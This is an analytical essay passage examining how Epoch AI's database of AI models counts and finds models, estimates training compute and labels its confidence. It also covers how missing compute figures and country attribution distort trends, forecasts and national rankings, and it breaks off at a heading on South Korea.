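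Epoch AI's 2025 report counts separate training runs. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek made its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 from its language model DeepSeek-V3, so the report counts the two as one. Epoch AI accepts that some variants are significant in their own right, but it would have trouble tracking them all. According to Epoch AI, the EU's guidelines instead treat a modified model as distinct if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

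A hypothetical example shows how much these definitions differ. A developer trains a small model and a large one from scratch, then post-trains the large one twice, starting from the original each time. The first post-training run adds 2% to the large model's original training compute, and the second adds 40%.

| Counting rule | Models | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Every released version | 4 | Both originals and both variants |
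| EU guidelines, as Epoch AI describes them | 3 | Both originals and the 40% variant |
| Separate training runs | 2 | Both originals |
| Version with the most compute | 1 | The 40% variant |

If two companies' models are counted under different rules, one can appear to have released four times as many as the other despite having the same output. Counting rules also affect forecasts for regulators, since a projection based on separate training runs will be too low for a law that covers every deployed variant.

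### How many models each filter removes

Most studies of compute combine several filters because they need models that are notable and have a compute figure. Epoch AI's 2025 report shows how many models these filters exclude.

| Models in the database, May 2025 | Number | Share of the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Probably above 10^23 FLOP | at least 324 | 100% |
| Also notable | 156 | 48% |
| Also with a specific compute estimate | 84 | 26% |

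Epoch AI can often tell that a model passed 10^23 FLOP but not by how much, so the last row has far fewer models than the second. Together, the filters remove about three in four models. Epoch AI concludes that its projections could be too low by a factor of four or more for models two to three orders of magnitude below the frontier. Even that factor is based on comparing the notable models with others already in the database, not with every model developers have trained.

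Malik's counts from March 2026 suggest that the notability filter has since become more selective for large-scale models. Of the 491 models in the large-scale file, only 157 (32%) were also in the notable file. The comparison with May 2025 is rough, because the large-scale file includes doubtful cases and Malik matched models by name, which misses those named differently in the two files. Still, the large-scale group has grown considerably, while the number of its models that are also in the notable group has hardly changed. Only 37 of the 137 frontier models were in the large-scale file. Most of the others presumably led the field before anyone trained a model with 10^23 FLOP.

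Filters can change a trend as well as a total. Epoch AI counted 70 notable base models from 2023, of which 44 had known compute. Since 2010 the number of notable base models had grown by 12% a year, but the number with known compute had grown by 18%. If both rates continue, the gap closes:

| Year | All notable base models | Those with known compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 (counted) | 70 | 44 |
| 2025 (extrapolated) | 88 | 61 |
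| 2030 (extrapolated) | 155 | 140 |

Epoch AI takes the narrowing gap as a sign that missing compute figures have a fairly small effect on its projections. But the two rates can't both last, because after another two years there would be more notable models with known compute than notable models. Part of the 18% must reflect compute becoming known for a larger share of models over the period. Epoch AI also reports that the number of notable models with known compute has fallen slightly since 2021, which it attributes mainly to gaps and delays in the data.

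### Forecasting from the filtered record

Epoch AI uses these counts to project how many models will exceed a given compute threshold. It estimates the largest training run of each future year from spending on chips, the computing power a dollar buys and the length of the run. It uses data from 2010 to 2024 to estimate how other models' compute is distributed below the largest, and adjusts the top of that distribution for the number of models it expects within a factor of ten of the largest. It then extrapolates the number of notable models per year, draws that many at random from the distribution and counts those above the threshold.

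The median projection has about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. A conservative scenario gives 61 by 2030 and an aggressive one gives 528. Much of that range comes from different assumptions about future investment, but the way Epoch AI reads the past record also matters. Adding three or four models a year fits the yearly counts from 2010 to 2024 slightly better than exponential growth does. It leads to 68 new notable models with known compute in 2030, while the exponential trend leads to 162. (Compounding 18% growth from the actual count in 2023 gives the lower figure of 140 in the table.)

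Epoch AI tested the method by withholding recent data. Using data up to 2022, its predictions for the number of new models in 2024 were off by 5 on average across four thresholds. Using data up to 2019, they were off by 8.5. Both the predictions and the outcomes come from the notable subset, so the test measures how well Epoch AI can predict future entries in that subset, but not how many models the subset leaves out.

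*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by Kumar and Manning, also extrapolates only from notable models. It projects 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and 45 to 148 above 10^26 FLOP, with a median of 81. Epoch AI's median for 10^26 FLOP reaches 81 about a year earlier. The paper also considers a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date. Between 6 and 35 models a year would pass it, with the median staying between 14 and 16. A regulator could plan its staffing more easily with this threshold than with a fixed one, which more models pass every year.

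The notable subset misses many models below the frontier, so Kumar and Manning treated their medians as closer to lower bounds. The undercount could be large by the end of 2028. If the largest training run grows by 4x a year from 10^26 FLOP in February 2025, it will pass 10^28 FLOP in the middle of 2028, and a model at 10^25 FLOP will be three orders of magnitude behind, as a model at 10^23 FLOP was in 2025. The subset missed three in four models at 10^23 FLOP that year. If it missed the same share at 10^25 FLOP in 2028, the median of 165 would correspond to about 650 models.

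Such a large shortfall seems unlikely under the rules that Kumar and Manning quoted, because a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $14 million at Llama 2-70B's prices, well above the flat $1 million minimum. The later 1% rule is harder to meet. Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027, which would put the minimum at $10 million. Newer chips also make a run of 10^25 FLOP cheaper each year, so models just above that level could soon fail the cost test. Kumar and Manning's warning therefore applies more strongly to the database under its 2026 rules than to the version they used.

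## How models are found, entered and checked

Epoch AI can apply its notability tests and compute thresholds only to models it knows about. Before a model is added to the database, someone has to find it and a document that describes it, fill in the fields, and get the entry through review. Epoch AI has described the search step in most detail for large-scale models.

### The 2024 search for large-scale models

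Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, listed 81 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and explained where they had looked for models. They collected every model that had plausibly used that much compute, then estimated a model's training compute if the developer had not reported it.

| Source | What Epoch AI checked |
|---|---|
| Papers With Code, a site that linked papers to their code and benchmark results | The top model on every benchmark with over 100 evaluations, and every model with at least 1 billion parameters |
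| Hugging Face, an online repository of downloadable models | Models with over 100 downloads and at least 1 billion parameters |
| Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models | Its table of large models and its leaderboard of language models, HELM |
| Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers and vote for one | Every listed model likely to have used at least 10^23 FLOP |
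| SuperCLUE and OpenCompass, leaderboards for Chinese-language tasks | Models missing from Epoch AI's database |
| Web searches in 15 languages | The top 100 results for each of three to six keywords, from 2020 onwards |
| Company blogs, press releases and newsletters | Announcements of large models, though not exhaustively |
| Scholarly searches and bibliographies | Highly influential research, though not exhaustively |

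Epoch AI searched for models in Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, French, German, Hebrew, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Persian, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Turkish and Urdu. It used the most popular search engine for each language, which was Baidu for Chinese, Yandex for Russian, Naver for Korean and Google for the rest. For Chinese, the team translated terms such as "chatbot", "trillion parameter" and "large AI model" with Google Translate, searched for them on Baidu and noted every AI model in the first 100 results. They then checked whether each model had passed 10^23 FLOP. The team used three to six keywords in each of the 15 languages, covering between 4,500 and 9,000 search results in total. Chinese-language media were among the most productive sources, and the team found many large models there that it had not known about.

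Companies had developed 71 of the 81 models and universities 2. Another 6 came from collaborations between the two, and government institutions built the remaining 2. Language models made up 69 of the total, and the public could download 38. (Epoch AI put a further 86 models in a separate table because it could not confirm their compute.)

The scholarly searches found no models that the other methods had missed. Of the 81 models, 53 had a publication in an academic format (17 peer-reviewed and 36 preprints or similar), but the other sources had already found these models. The remaining 28 had no such publication, so a search of bibliographies was unlikely to find them.

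The ratio of 71 to 2 is probably about right for large models, even though the company blogs Epoch AI read belonged to five large developers. Epoch AI also looked at Papers With Code and Hugging Face, which were open to universities, and an academic group that had trained a model of this size would have had good reason to publicise it. Few university groups could pay for a run of 10^23 FLOP, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars at the time. The ratio is little evidence of who trains small models.

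By October 2024 the list had grown to 127 models known to exceed the threshold and 94 that probably did, according to an Epoch AI page. The same page gives the number of large-scale models "with known compute" as 221, but that is the sum of both groups.

Rahman and colleagues do not give the number of models that each source produced. Those numbers would help, because the overlap between two searches gives a rough idea of how many models both missed. Suppose leaderboards turn up 50 models and news searches 40, with 32 in common. The news searches have then found 32 of the 50 leaderboard models, or 64%. If they found the same share of all large models, the total is

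40 / 0.64 ≈ 63

The two searches together found 58 different models, so about five are missing. The number missing is probably higher, because well-publicised models are more likely to appear in both searches and obscure ones in neither.

### What each source tends to miss

A leaderboard lists only models that somebody has tested and submitted. On Papers With Code, Epoch AI also looked only at the top model for each benchmark, so it had to find any large model in second place some other way. The requirement of 100 evaluations favours popular subjects such as image recognition over small fields. A benchmark needs only ten submissions from three research groups to count in the notability tests, so a model can hold a record that would make it notable on a benchmark that this kind of search never reaches.

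*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents problems with Chatbot Arena. A few companies could test several private versions of a model and withdraw the scores they didn't like. Meta tried 27 such versions before it released Llama 4. The site also removed open models more often than closed ones and showed them to users less, so 83 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) together received only about 30% of the data. Inflated scores mattered little for the 2024 search because Epoch AI considered every listed model that was likely to be large enough, whatever its rank. Removals matter more, because someone reading the current list won't find models the site has taken down.

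Hugging Face has the opposite bias, since a company that keeps its model's parameters private has nothing there to download. The minimum of 100 downloads is low and probably excludes few serious models. The minimum of 1 billion parameters needs more thought. Using the rule of six operations per parameter and token, a language model of that size reaches 10^23 FLOP after

10^23 / (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13 tokens

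or about 17 trillion. Llama 2-70B read 2 trillion, so in early 2024 the filter was unlikely to exclude a language model that belonged on the list. Leading models now train on tens of trillions of tokens, as Stanford HAI reports. At 30 trillion, a model with 600 million parameters would pass 10^23 FLOP and still fall below the filter.

Bibliographies and scholarly searches favour academic work and papers that other researchers already cite, but they are still the main way to find old models. For the six decades before 2010, Epoch AI relies on textbooks and reviews and has made no systematic search, which is one reason why only 215 of the 3,545 models in its database in June 2026 came from that period. Epoch AI considers its coverage best for language and vision models since 2018. The database has 1,801 language models and 536 vision models from those years, compared with 131 and 152 from 2010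 to 2018. Coverage of fields such as audio generation is probably thinner in both periods.

News searches find what companies announce, and keywords like "trillion parameter" find companies that advertise the size of their models. If a firm builds a model into a product without describing it, the model can be missing from every source in the table. Rahman and colleagues name the security products Darktrace and McAfee and the chatbot service Dante as typical cases. Sometimes it isn't clear whether a product has its own model. Salesforce's EinsteinGPT might have been running on a model from OpenAI or on a customised one, and Epoch AI couldn't tell which. The writing services YouChat and rytr both used OpenAI's GPT models, so neither was a missing entry.

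### The loss of Papers With Code

Papers With Code supplied Epoch AI with benchmark leaders and a list of large models. It started in 2018 as a community project and disappeared in mid-2025. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) describes the loss, including that of historical benchmark tables and leaderboards for individual tasks, as not fully recoverable. However, an explainer from the online course provider Coursera describes two surviving archives, one of them a community copy on Hugging Face that includes evaluation tables. Both archives stop in July 2025, so they can still help people find older models but not new ones.

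Hugging Face said it would continue the project, and the old address now leads to its Trending Papers page. That page shows popular research with its code but doesn't record the best result on each benchmark. A closer replacement arrived in May 2026, when a member of Hugging Face's open-source team launched a new site under the old name. *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Niels, 2026) reported about 3,000 evaluations after the first week. Users can submit papers, code repositories or blog posts, and an AI system adds the task labels and results.

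For about ten months, nobody could look up new record results on Papers With Code. The new site's coverage is also narrower at first, because Niels is starting with results for models that work with Transformers, Hugging Face's software library. People can download most of those models. Until the site covers more closed models, its leaderboards will be a poor guide to which model is best overall.

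In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Papers With Code as a source of the models already in its database, but it may no longer use the site to find new ones. Its June 2026 account of its search process omits the site and refers more generally to benchmarks, news coverage and releases from important laboratories. The account does not identify which leaderboards replaced Papers With Code.

For its list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, last described in mid-2025, Epoch AI first reviewed all recent releases from seven companies known to have enough chips for such a training run: ByteDance, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. To find models from other developers, it looked for language models that scored at least as well on benchmarks as the weakest of three models known to exceed the threshold. It also checked two Chinese leaderboards and the most-downloaded large models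 on Hugging Face. Video generators had no standard benchmark, so staff examined the leading services one by one.

The search produced 33 models, plus 22 that Epoch AI thought were below the threshold but could not confidently rule out. It should work well for good models from rich companies. It could miss a disappointing model that a lesser-known developer trained with 10^25 FLOP, because the model's scores would be too low to attract attention. Companies also have some reason to keep quiet about such failures.

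### The weekly routine and its delays

Epoch AI now runs an automated weekly search through Google's search API, and staff add models they come across while following academic publications, press releases and online news. Anyone outside the organization can report a missing model by email. Epoch AI says it adds entries almost daily, including new releases and older models it has only just identified as notable. The database grew by 186 models between 13 June and late November 2026, or about eight a week.

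In 2024, Epoch AI planned to search less often in other languages. An automated search would cover five of the 15 languages each month, so that each was searched every three months and no model went unnoticed for longer. Epoch AI now describes a weekly search but doesn't mention languages. Either it has sped up the rotation or the weekly search is mainly in English. The difference affects how soon a model from Turkey, for example, could appear in the database.

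Epoch AI says it aims to add major models within two weeks and the best-known releases within days, but that less prominent models can take months. Staff add some of these only when they review the research on a subject and find models they missed.

A model's row may also appear well before its compute figure, because staff enter what they can easily find on the day and often leave the estimate for later. The downloadable file updates daily, so someone who downloads it before the estimate is added gets the model's name and date but no compute figure. The model will be included in a count of models but not in a compute growth rate, which adds to the distortion that reporting delays cause in the data for recent years.

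### Filling in the row

Each row in Epoch AI's table has notes fields, where contributors are supposed to write their calculations and the page or table where they found each number. The 2024 guide required a separate worked notebook for any calculation with more than about five terms. These notes let outsiders check an estimate, and 45% of the rows have them.

When a developer does not report training compute, Epoch AI prefers to count operations, which avoids the guess at utilisation. Sometimes it has no choice but to start from the hardware. For ImageGPT, an image-generating model from 2020, the developers reported only that training took roughly 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip. Epoch AI assumed that the model used 16-bit numbers, at which the chip can do 125 trillion operations a second, and that it ran at 30% of that speed:

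2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.30 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

At 50% utilisation, the estimate would be 1.35 × 10^22. The number format can matter more than the utilisation. MedBERT, a model for medical records, was trained on one V100 for a week, but its developers did not report the format or whether they used the chip's faster circuits for matrix arithmetic. Epoch AI says these unknowns alone could change the estimate by a factor of four.

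Epoch AI uses a language model to sort models by number format, which saves time. In a test on 192 models, it mislabeled about eight (4%). That is a good result for a label, but a wrong format can make a compute estimate several times too high or too low.

When a developer reports neither the hardware nor the design, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It plots the scores of models with known compute, fits a curve for each benchmark and reads off the compute that would normally produce the new model's score. It then takes the median across benchmarks. In tests on models whose compute was known, the method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put DeepSeek-V2 at 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

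The last step is to choose a confidence label, which covers compute, parameters and dataset size together and reflects the least certain of them. In early 2024, "Confident" meant that sources had reported all the inputs and that staff had made no significant assumptions. That June, Epoch AI redefined the labels as 90% ranges, so an estimate that rests on an assumption can now be "Confident" if the assumption makes little difference. The changelog has no entry about relabelling the older rows.

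### Review and correction

Epoch AI set out its review process in the 2024 guide. Staff and contractors could add models directly, while entries from the public went to the database manager first. A new entry had the status "Unverified" until the manager had reviewed it, and the public view of notable models left it out. The reviewer had a short checklist:

1. Complete any mandatory field that is still empty.
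2. Check that the values look reasonable, for instance by comparing the model's size with its peers and its compute with other models from the same year.
3. Check that the calculations follow the guidelines and that the confidence label fits, with closer scrutiny for values that claim to be more certain.

Reviewers were not expected to redo all the work, but the guide advised them to check a new contributor's entries thoroughly. It also called for the manager to arrange occasional spot checks of the database. It gave no schedule or sample size for these, and no error rate from earlier rounds.

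Comparing a model with its peers catches large mistakes, such as a parameter count with three extra zeros, but is much less useful for catching smaller ones. For example, Meta reported 3.3 million chip-hours for the whole Llama 2 family, of which 1.72 million went into the 70B model. A contributor who mistakenly used the family total for the 70B model would get about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 7.7 × 10^23. Neither figure would look odd, because training compute varies by several orders of magnitude among models released in the same year, and the error is small enough to fit within the "Confident" range. Counting the operations would expose the error, but this second calculation is possible only when the developer has published enough details, and the checklist didn't require it.

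The comparison can also mislead reviewers, who may question a correct figure because the model is unusual and miss a wrong one that is close to the trend. If they correct errors mainly when a model looks strange, the database entries will fit the trend more closely than the models really do. There is no evidence of how often this happens. To find out, Epoch AI would have to recheck a random sample of entries, including ordinary-looking ones.

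Some simple gaps that a short script could find have survived review. In November 2026, 13 of the 3,731 rows had no publication date, although the 2024 guide made the date mandatory, and 41 had no link to a source. At least 20 rows had a method for estimating compute but no compute figure. Some of those omissions may be deliberate, because Epoch AI sometimes concludes from indirect evidence that a model was very large without giving a number.

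Under the 2024 guide, a person who spotted a mistake left a comment on the cell explaining the problem and, if possible, giving a better figure. Someone then compared the two values and kept the right one. If nobody could work out the right value, the entry got the status "Wrong" and disappeared from the public view of notable models until someone could fix it. Epoch AI could reject an addition to an existing row if the proposer didn't answer questions within a week. Today it asks the public to report mistakes by email.

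Public corrections work best for famous models, whose entries many people read, and for developers who know about the database and care how they appear in it. A company has more reason to report that its model is missing than that Epoch AI has overestimated the model's size. If a developer reports a figure wrongly, readers and reviewers can correct it only if other published details contradict it. Reviewing existing rows also doesn't reveal missing models, so Epoch AI has invited suggestions, and in 2024 it was still offering payment for reports of missing systems.

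Corrections and late additions also change figures that other people have already published. In 2024 each row showed when someone last edited it but not what they changed, and the changelog does not list changes to individual models. Stanford HAI warns that its yearly counts may differ from those in the previous year's report because Epoch AI keeps adding new and historic models. Stanford HAI's 2026 report uses a copy of the data from 12 February, so Epoch AI had about two months to find a model released in December 2025.

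## Models whose developers do not disclose training compute

Models without a training compute figure do not appear in charts of training compute, even if they are in the database, because Epoch AI's chart tool shows only models with a value for the quantity on the axis. Regressions on training compute also exclude them. In late November 2026, 1,429 of the 3,731 models in the database (38%) had a compute figure, so the other 2,302 had no effect on any compute trend.

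### Coverage by field

Parameter counts are much easier to find than training compute. Epoch AI has them for 2,377 models (64%), so at least 948 models have a parameter count but no compute figure. Training cost is the scarcest of the three main measures, with 225 entries (6%).

Developers often put the parameter count in a model's name, but training compute usually has to be worked out from several details. Estimating it from hardware requires the type of chip (known for 1,199 models), the number of chips (860), the training time (558) and the utilisation (at most 88).

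Training compute can be missing because of incomplete reporting as well as secrecy. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) uses data from only two image-recognition tasks, partly because many deep learning papers leave out even basic details of the computing they used. The models affected by omissions in academic papers are usually small, but companies are withholding details of some of the largest models.

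Developers are also disclosing less. According to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers reveal, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with lower scores in areas including compute. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time for several of their most resource-intensive models. Those three companies produced 38 of the 95 notable models of 2025.

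### Four gaps in the record of company models

In the simplest case, a company announces a model without giving technical details, as Anthropic did with Claude 3 and OpenAI did with its video generator Sora in early 2024. Epoch AI lists such a model with an empty compute field, which it can fill later if it finds enough evidence. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had used benchmark scores to estimate Claude 3 Opus's training compute at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, but it still had no figure for Sora.

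With some products, outsiders can't tell whether there is a separate model to record. In the 2024 search for large models, Rahman and colleagues had this difficulty with Salesforce's EinsteinGPT and with the chatbots on Microsoft's Azure service, which might have used a Microsoft model or GPT-4. They were almost certain that Tako, ByteDance's chatbot for TikTok, did not run on GPT-4, but they could not tell how much compute or data had gone into it. Epoch AI would count some models twice if it gave every such product a row, and would miss some if it left them all out.

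Companies also train models only for their own use, such as those that choose which posts or adverts people see. These models enter the database only if the company describes them. The table behind Epoch AI's chart of compute since 2010 includes only one recommendation system among its entries up to mid-2022, Facebook's DLRM-2020, although most large shopping and social media sites used such systems by then.

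A developer may train a large model and never announce it. Rahman and colleagues did not know how many such models existed. They suggested identifying the organisations capable of training one, but did not attempt it. Even a complete list of those organisations would not show which of them had trained an unannounced model.

Better compute estimates help with models that companies have announced. They do nothing for a model that has no row.

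### What the confidence labels mean

Epoch AI mainly handles undisclosed training compute by estimating it and labeling the estimate's uncertainty. Each label stands for a 90% range around the recorded value. The table shows these ranges for a model recorded at 10^25 FLOP.

| Label | Accurate within a factor of | Range for a recorded 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 |
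| Likely | 10 | 10^24 to 10^26 |
| Speculative | about 30 | about 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26 |

The top of the Speculative range is almost a thousand times the bottom. If compute grows 5x a year, that gap equals more than four years of growth.

Speculative estimates rest almost entirely on plausible ranges for details the developer did not report. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-4, whose hardware and training time it estimated from second-hand reports. Its list of models above 10^25 FLOP uses a different scale, on which the GPT-4 estimate is "Low-precision", one grade better than "Speculative", so labels from the two sources aren't interchangeable.

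Epoch AI's charts label Speculative values with a small question mark. This warning is easy to lose when copying the numbers into another chart, and an ordinary regression gives a Speculative value the same weight as a Confident one.

The confidence labels apply only to fields that are filled in, so a row marked Confident may have a reliable parameter count but no compute figure. Of the 3,535 rows with an entry in the confidence column, at least 2,106 have no compute figure.

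Some compute estimates have changed by far more than their confidence labels allow. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues listed DeepMind's Go-playing systems AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero as the first models above 10^23 FLOP. In December 2026, the table behind Epoch AI's compute chart listed them at 3.4 × 10^20 and 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, so the old figures were at least 290 and 150 times higher, respectively. The new figures may leave out the simulated games that generated the training data, since Epoch AI said in 2024 that these games used most of the compute. If so, the definition of training compute changed, and the confidence labels don't cover such changes.

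### The table of unconfirmed large models

Rahman and colleagues compiled their 2024 table of models that might have passed 10^23 FLOP in four steps:

1. Take the models in the database that came out in 2022 or later and have no compute figure.
2. Remove those with fewer than 3 billion parameters or 10 billion training data points.
3. Remove those that developers made by fine-tuning another model.
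4. Inspect the rest and remove any that probably fall below 10^23 FLOP, judging by evidence such as their hardware or capabilities.

The size limits are loose. By the rule of six operations per parameter and token, a language model that only just met both would have used

6 × (3 × 10^9) × 10^10 = 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP

or less than 1/500 of the threshold. The decision therefore depended heavily on the manual inspection, and Rahman and colleagues accepted that some of the models they kept might be too small.

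The table had 86 entries, and the confirmed list had 81. Adding the table's entries to the list moved Anthropic and Alibaba up the ranking of developers and raised the share of image generators, video generators and robotics models, though language models still dominated. Companies that sell video generators, such as Runway, typically don't describe their data or hardware, and robotics developers often collect their own data instead of using well-documented public datasets.

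The current large-scale subset includes both confirmed and possible cases, which is good enough for a rough count. Models with an empty compute field can't help estimate how fast training compute is growing, because they have no value to plot.

### Leading models without a firm figure

Epoch AI lists 33 models released by mid-2025 that are thought to exceed 10^25 FLOP, but gives no compute figure for eight of them, four from OpenAI and four from Google. The table shows the 2025 models with no figure or only a speculative one.

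| Model | Developer | Recorded compute | Evidence that it passed 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | None | Better performance than GPT-4.5, and more hardware available |
| o3 | OpenAI | None | Probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | Google | None | Performance at least equal to Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | None | Probably built on a model at least as capable as Gemini 1.5 Pro |
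| Veo 3 | Google | None | Better video than Meta's Movie Gen, which used slightly under 10^25 FLOP |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | Larger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 5.0 × 10^25 (speculative) | Possibly a scaled-up Claude 3.5 Sonnet |

Some estimates are based on other estimates rather than on published numbers, as with Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at roughly 1 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP, assumed that Opus 4 was larger, and arrived at a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The recorded value is near the top of that range.

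Nine of the 33 estimates are labeled "High-precision". They are for models from Meta, Nvidia, xAI, Inflection and the Chinese developers ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu AI. None is for a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Stanford HAI warns that recent comparisons of American and Chinese training compute can't be fully substantiated because the American developers have not reported theirs directly.

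The record for 2026 appears even less complete. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed the training run for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Growth of 5x a year would have taken the largest run to about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by then. The largest runs may have stopped growing, nobody outside the companies may have been able to estimate the new ones, or Epoch AI's statement may have been out of date, since the same page also gave an old total for the size of the database.

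### A worked example

Suppose developers release ten leading models, one every six months, and training compute follows the trend in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, 0.7 orders of magnitude or about 5x a year. With t in years from the first release,

log10(C) = 23 + 0.7 × t

The first model uses 10^23 FLOP, and the tenth, four and a half years later, uses 1.4 × 10^26. Suppose the developers of the ninth and tenth models publish nothing about their compute.

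| Models in the fit | Growth per year | Largest known model | Known models above 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 5.0x | 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP | 4 |
| The eight disclosed | 5.0x | 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 2 |

Leaving out models with undisclosed training compute doesn't change the estimated growth rate, because those models fall exactly on the trend line. But the largest model with known compute used only a fifth as much as the actual largest model, and half of the models above the EU's compute threshold are missing.

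The estimated growth rate is wrong when the undisclosed models depart from the earlier trend. If both used three times as much compute as the trend line predicts, growth across all ten models would be 6.2x a year. If both used a third as much, growth would be 4.1x a year, and the ninth model would have used less compute than the eighth. In either case, the eight disclosed models would still give 5.0x, so the start of a change in the trend would not appear in the data.

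Stanford HAI finds that the largest reported parameter counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years while training compute has continued to rise. It thinks these counts probably understate the real growth because the leading companies have stopped reporting parameter counts too.

### Leaving models out or guessing

Omitting a model whose training compute is undisclosed gives the same growth rate as assuming that it follows the trend of the other models, because adding a point that lies exactly on a fitted line doesn't change the line. A rough estimate improves the fit if it is closer to the model's actual compute than the trend line is.

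GPT-5 shows how inaccurate the trend-line assumption can be. OpenAI had increased training compute by about 100x with each full generation, so extrapolating from Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 would give about 2 × 10^27 for GPT-5. But Epoch AI argues in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, which it puts at 6.4 × 10^25. On those figures, the extrapolation would be more than 30 times too high, whereas even a Speculative estimate should be closer than that 90% of the time.

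Guesses can also introduce errors. In the worked example, the two undisclosed models could be on the line while the estimates for both are wrong by the same factor.

| Error in both estimates | Growth if they are too low | Growth if they are too high |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 4.1x | 6.2x |
| Factor of 10 | 3.2x | 7.8x |
| Factor of 30 | 2.6x | 9.7x |

If one estimate is ten times too high and the other ten times too low, the errors mostly cancel, and estimated growth is between 4.7x and 5.3x. Errors in estimates based on benchmark scores are less likely to cancel, because newer models tend to need less compute for the same score. A curve fitted to older models therefore overestimates the compute of newer ones, and so overestimates growth. For this reason, Epoch AI declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's training compute from its benchmark scores.

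Reasoning models make training compute even harder to infer from benchmark scores. They do extra computation while answering, which can raise their scores without extra training. Further training on reasoning tasks also gives more performance for the same compute. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a model that cost $20 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train could match one that cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. Inferring the cheaper model's compute from its scores would give a figure about nine times too high.

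A rough estimate may still be better than a blank when one model accounts for much of a total. Epoch AI compared AI companies' spending on final training runs with their total research and development spending. It could estimate only that training Hailuo 02, a video generator from the Chinese company MiniMax, had probably cost between $5 million and $51 million. The median estimate of $18 million was about 40% of MiniMax's training total for 2025, which implies about $27 million for everything else. With Hailuo 02 included, the total could be anywhere from $32 million to $78 million. Omitting it would give a single figure of $27 million, which would look more precise but would almost certainly be too low.

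Epoch AI is right to include models like o3 when it counts models above a compute threshold, because counting requires only a judgement that the model passed the threshold. An analyst estimating a growth rate should fit the trend with and without the rough estimates and publish both results. The range should also allow for errors as large as the confidence labels imply. The random factor of up to two in the 2022 compute study would be far too small for a value labelled Speculative.

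Epoch AI warns against using compute estimates inferred from benchmark scores to study how scores depend on compute, because those estimates already assume a relationship between the two. Users can filter them out using the column for estimation method.

Censored regression, a statistical method for values known only to exceed some limit, could use the information that o3 probably took more than 10^25 FLOP without inventing an exact figure. The fit would favour lines that make a value above 10^25 likely at o3's release date, though it would still depend on Epoch AI being right that o3 passed the threshold.

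## Developers outside the English-speaking world and national counts

A model with no compute figure does not affect estimates of compute growth, but it still counts towards its country's total. Stanford HAI publishes these totals in its AI Index each April, and newspapers and ministries use them to rank countries. Missing a few models distorts the total much more for a country with five than for the United States, which had 50 on the list for 2025.

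### How a model gets its country

Stanford HAI takes the models that Epoch AI has flagged as notable and sorts them by country and year of release. Its chapter with the counts, *Research and Development* (2026), assigns a model to a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution there. The authors' nationality and the location of the company's headquarters don't matter, so a model whose paper came from an American company's laboratory in Beijing would count for China. A model with nine authors in the United States and one in Canada adds one to each country's total, whereas dividing the credit by author would add 0.9 and 0.1. If a company announces a model without a paper, someone has to choose the country another way, presumably by using the company's own.

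Double counting is common enough to affect the totals. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter, reprints AI Index figures by region for what appears to be Epoch AI's whole database. The regional figures add up to 3,685 models in May 2026, but the database held 3,545 in mid-June. At least 140 of the regional entries must therefore count a model already counted in another region.

Rahman and colleagues avoided double counting in their 2024 list of 81 large models by putting international collaborations in a separate category. They classified DeepMind, the London laboratory, as British until it merged with Google Brain in April 2023 and as multinational after that. DeepMind made all six of the British models on the list and two of the three multinational ones, so the UK's total depends entirely on how DeepMind is classified.

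| Treatment of DeepMind | United States | United Kingdom | Multinational |
|---|---|---|---|
| British until the merger, then multinational | 43 | 6 | 3 |
| British throughout | 43 | 8 | 1 |
| American throughout | 51 | 0 | 1 |

Under the first treatment, the UK appears to stop building large models in 2023, although DeepMind still had its researchers in London.

The AI Index has a similar problem. It includes DeepMind's research in Google's total, which was 12 notable models in 2025, while the UK had one. At least 11 of Google's models therefore did not count as British, even though one author in London should have been enough for a model to qualify. It seems unlikely that only one of the 12 had such an author. If nine had counted for the UK, it would have overtaken South Korea, which came third with five models, a count that later rose to eight.

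### South Korea's count from 2024 to 2026

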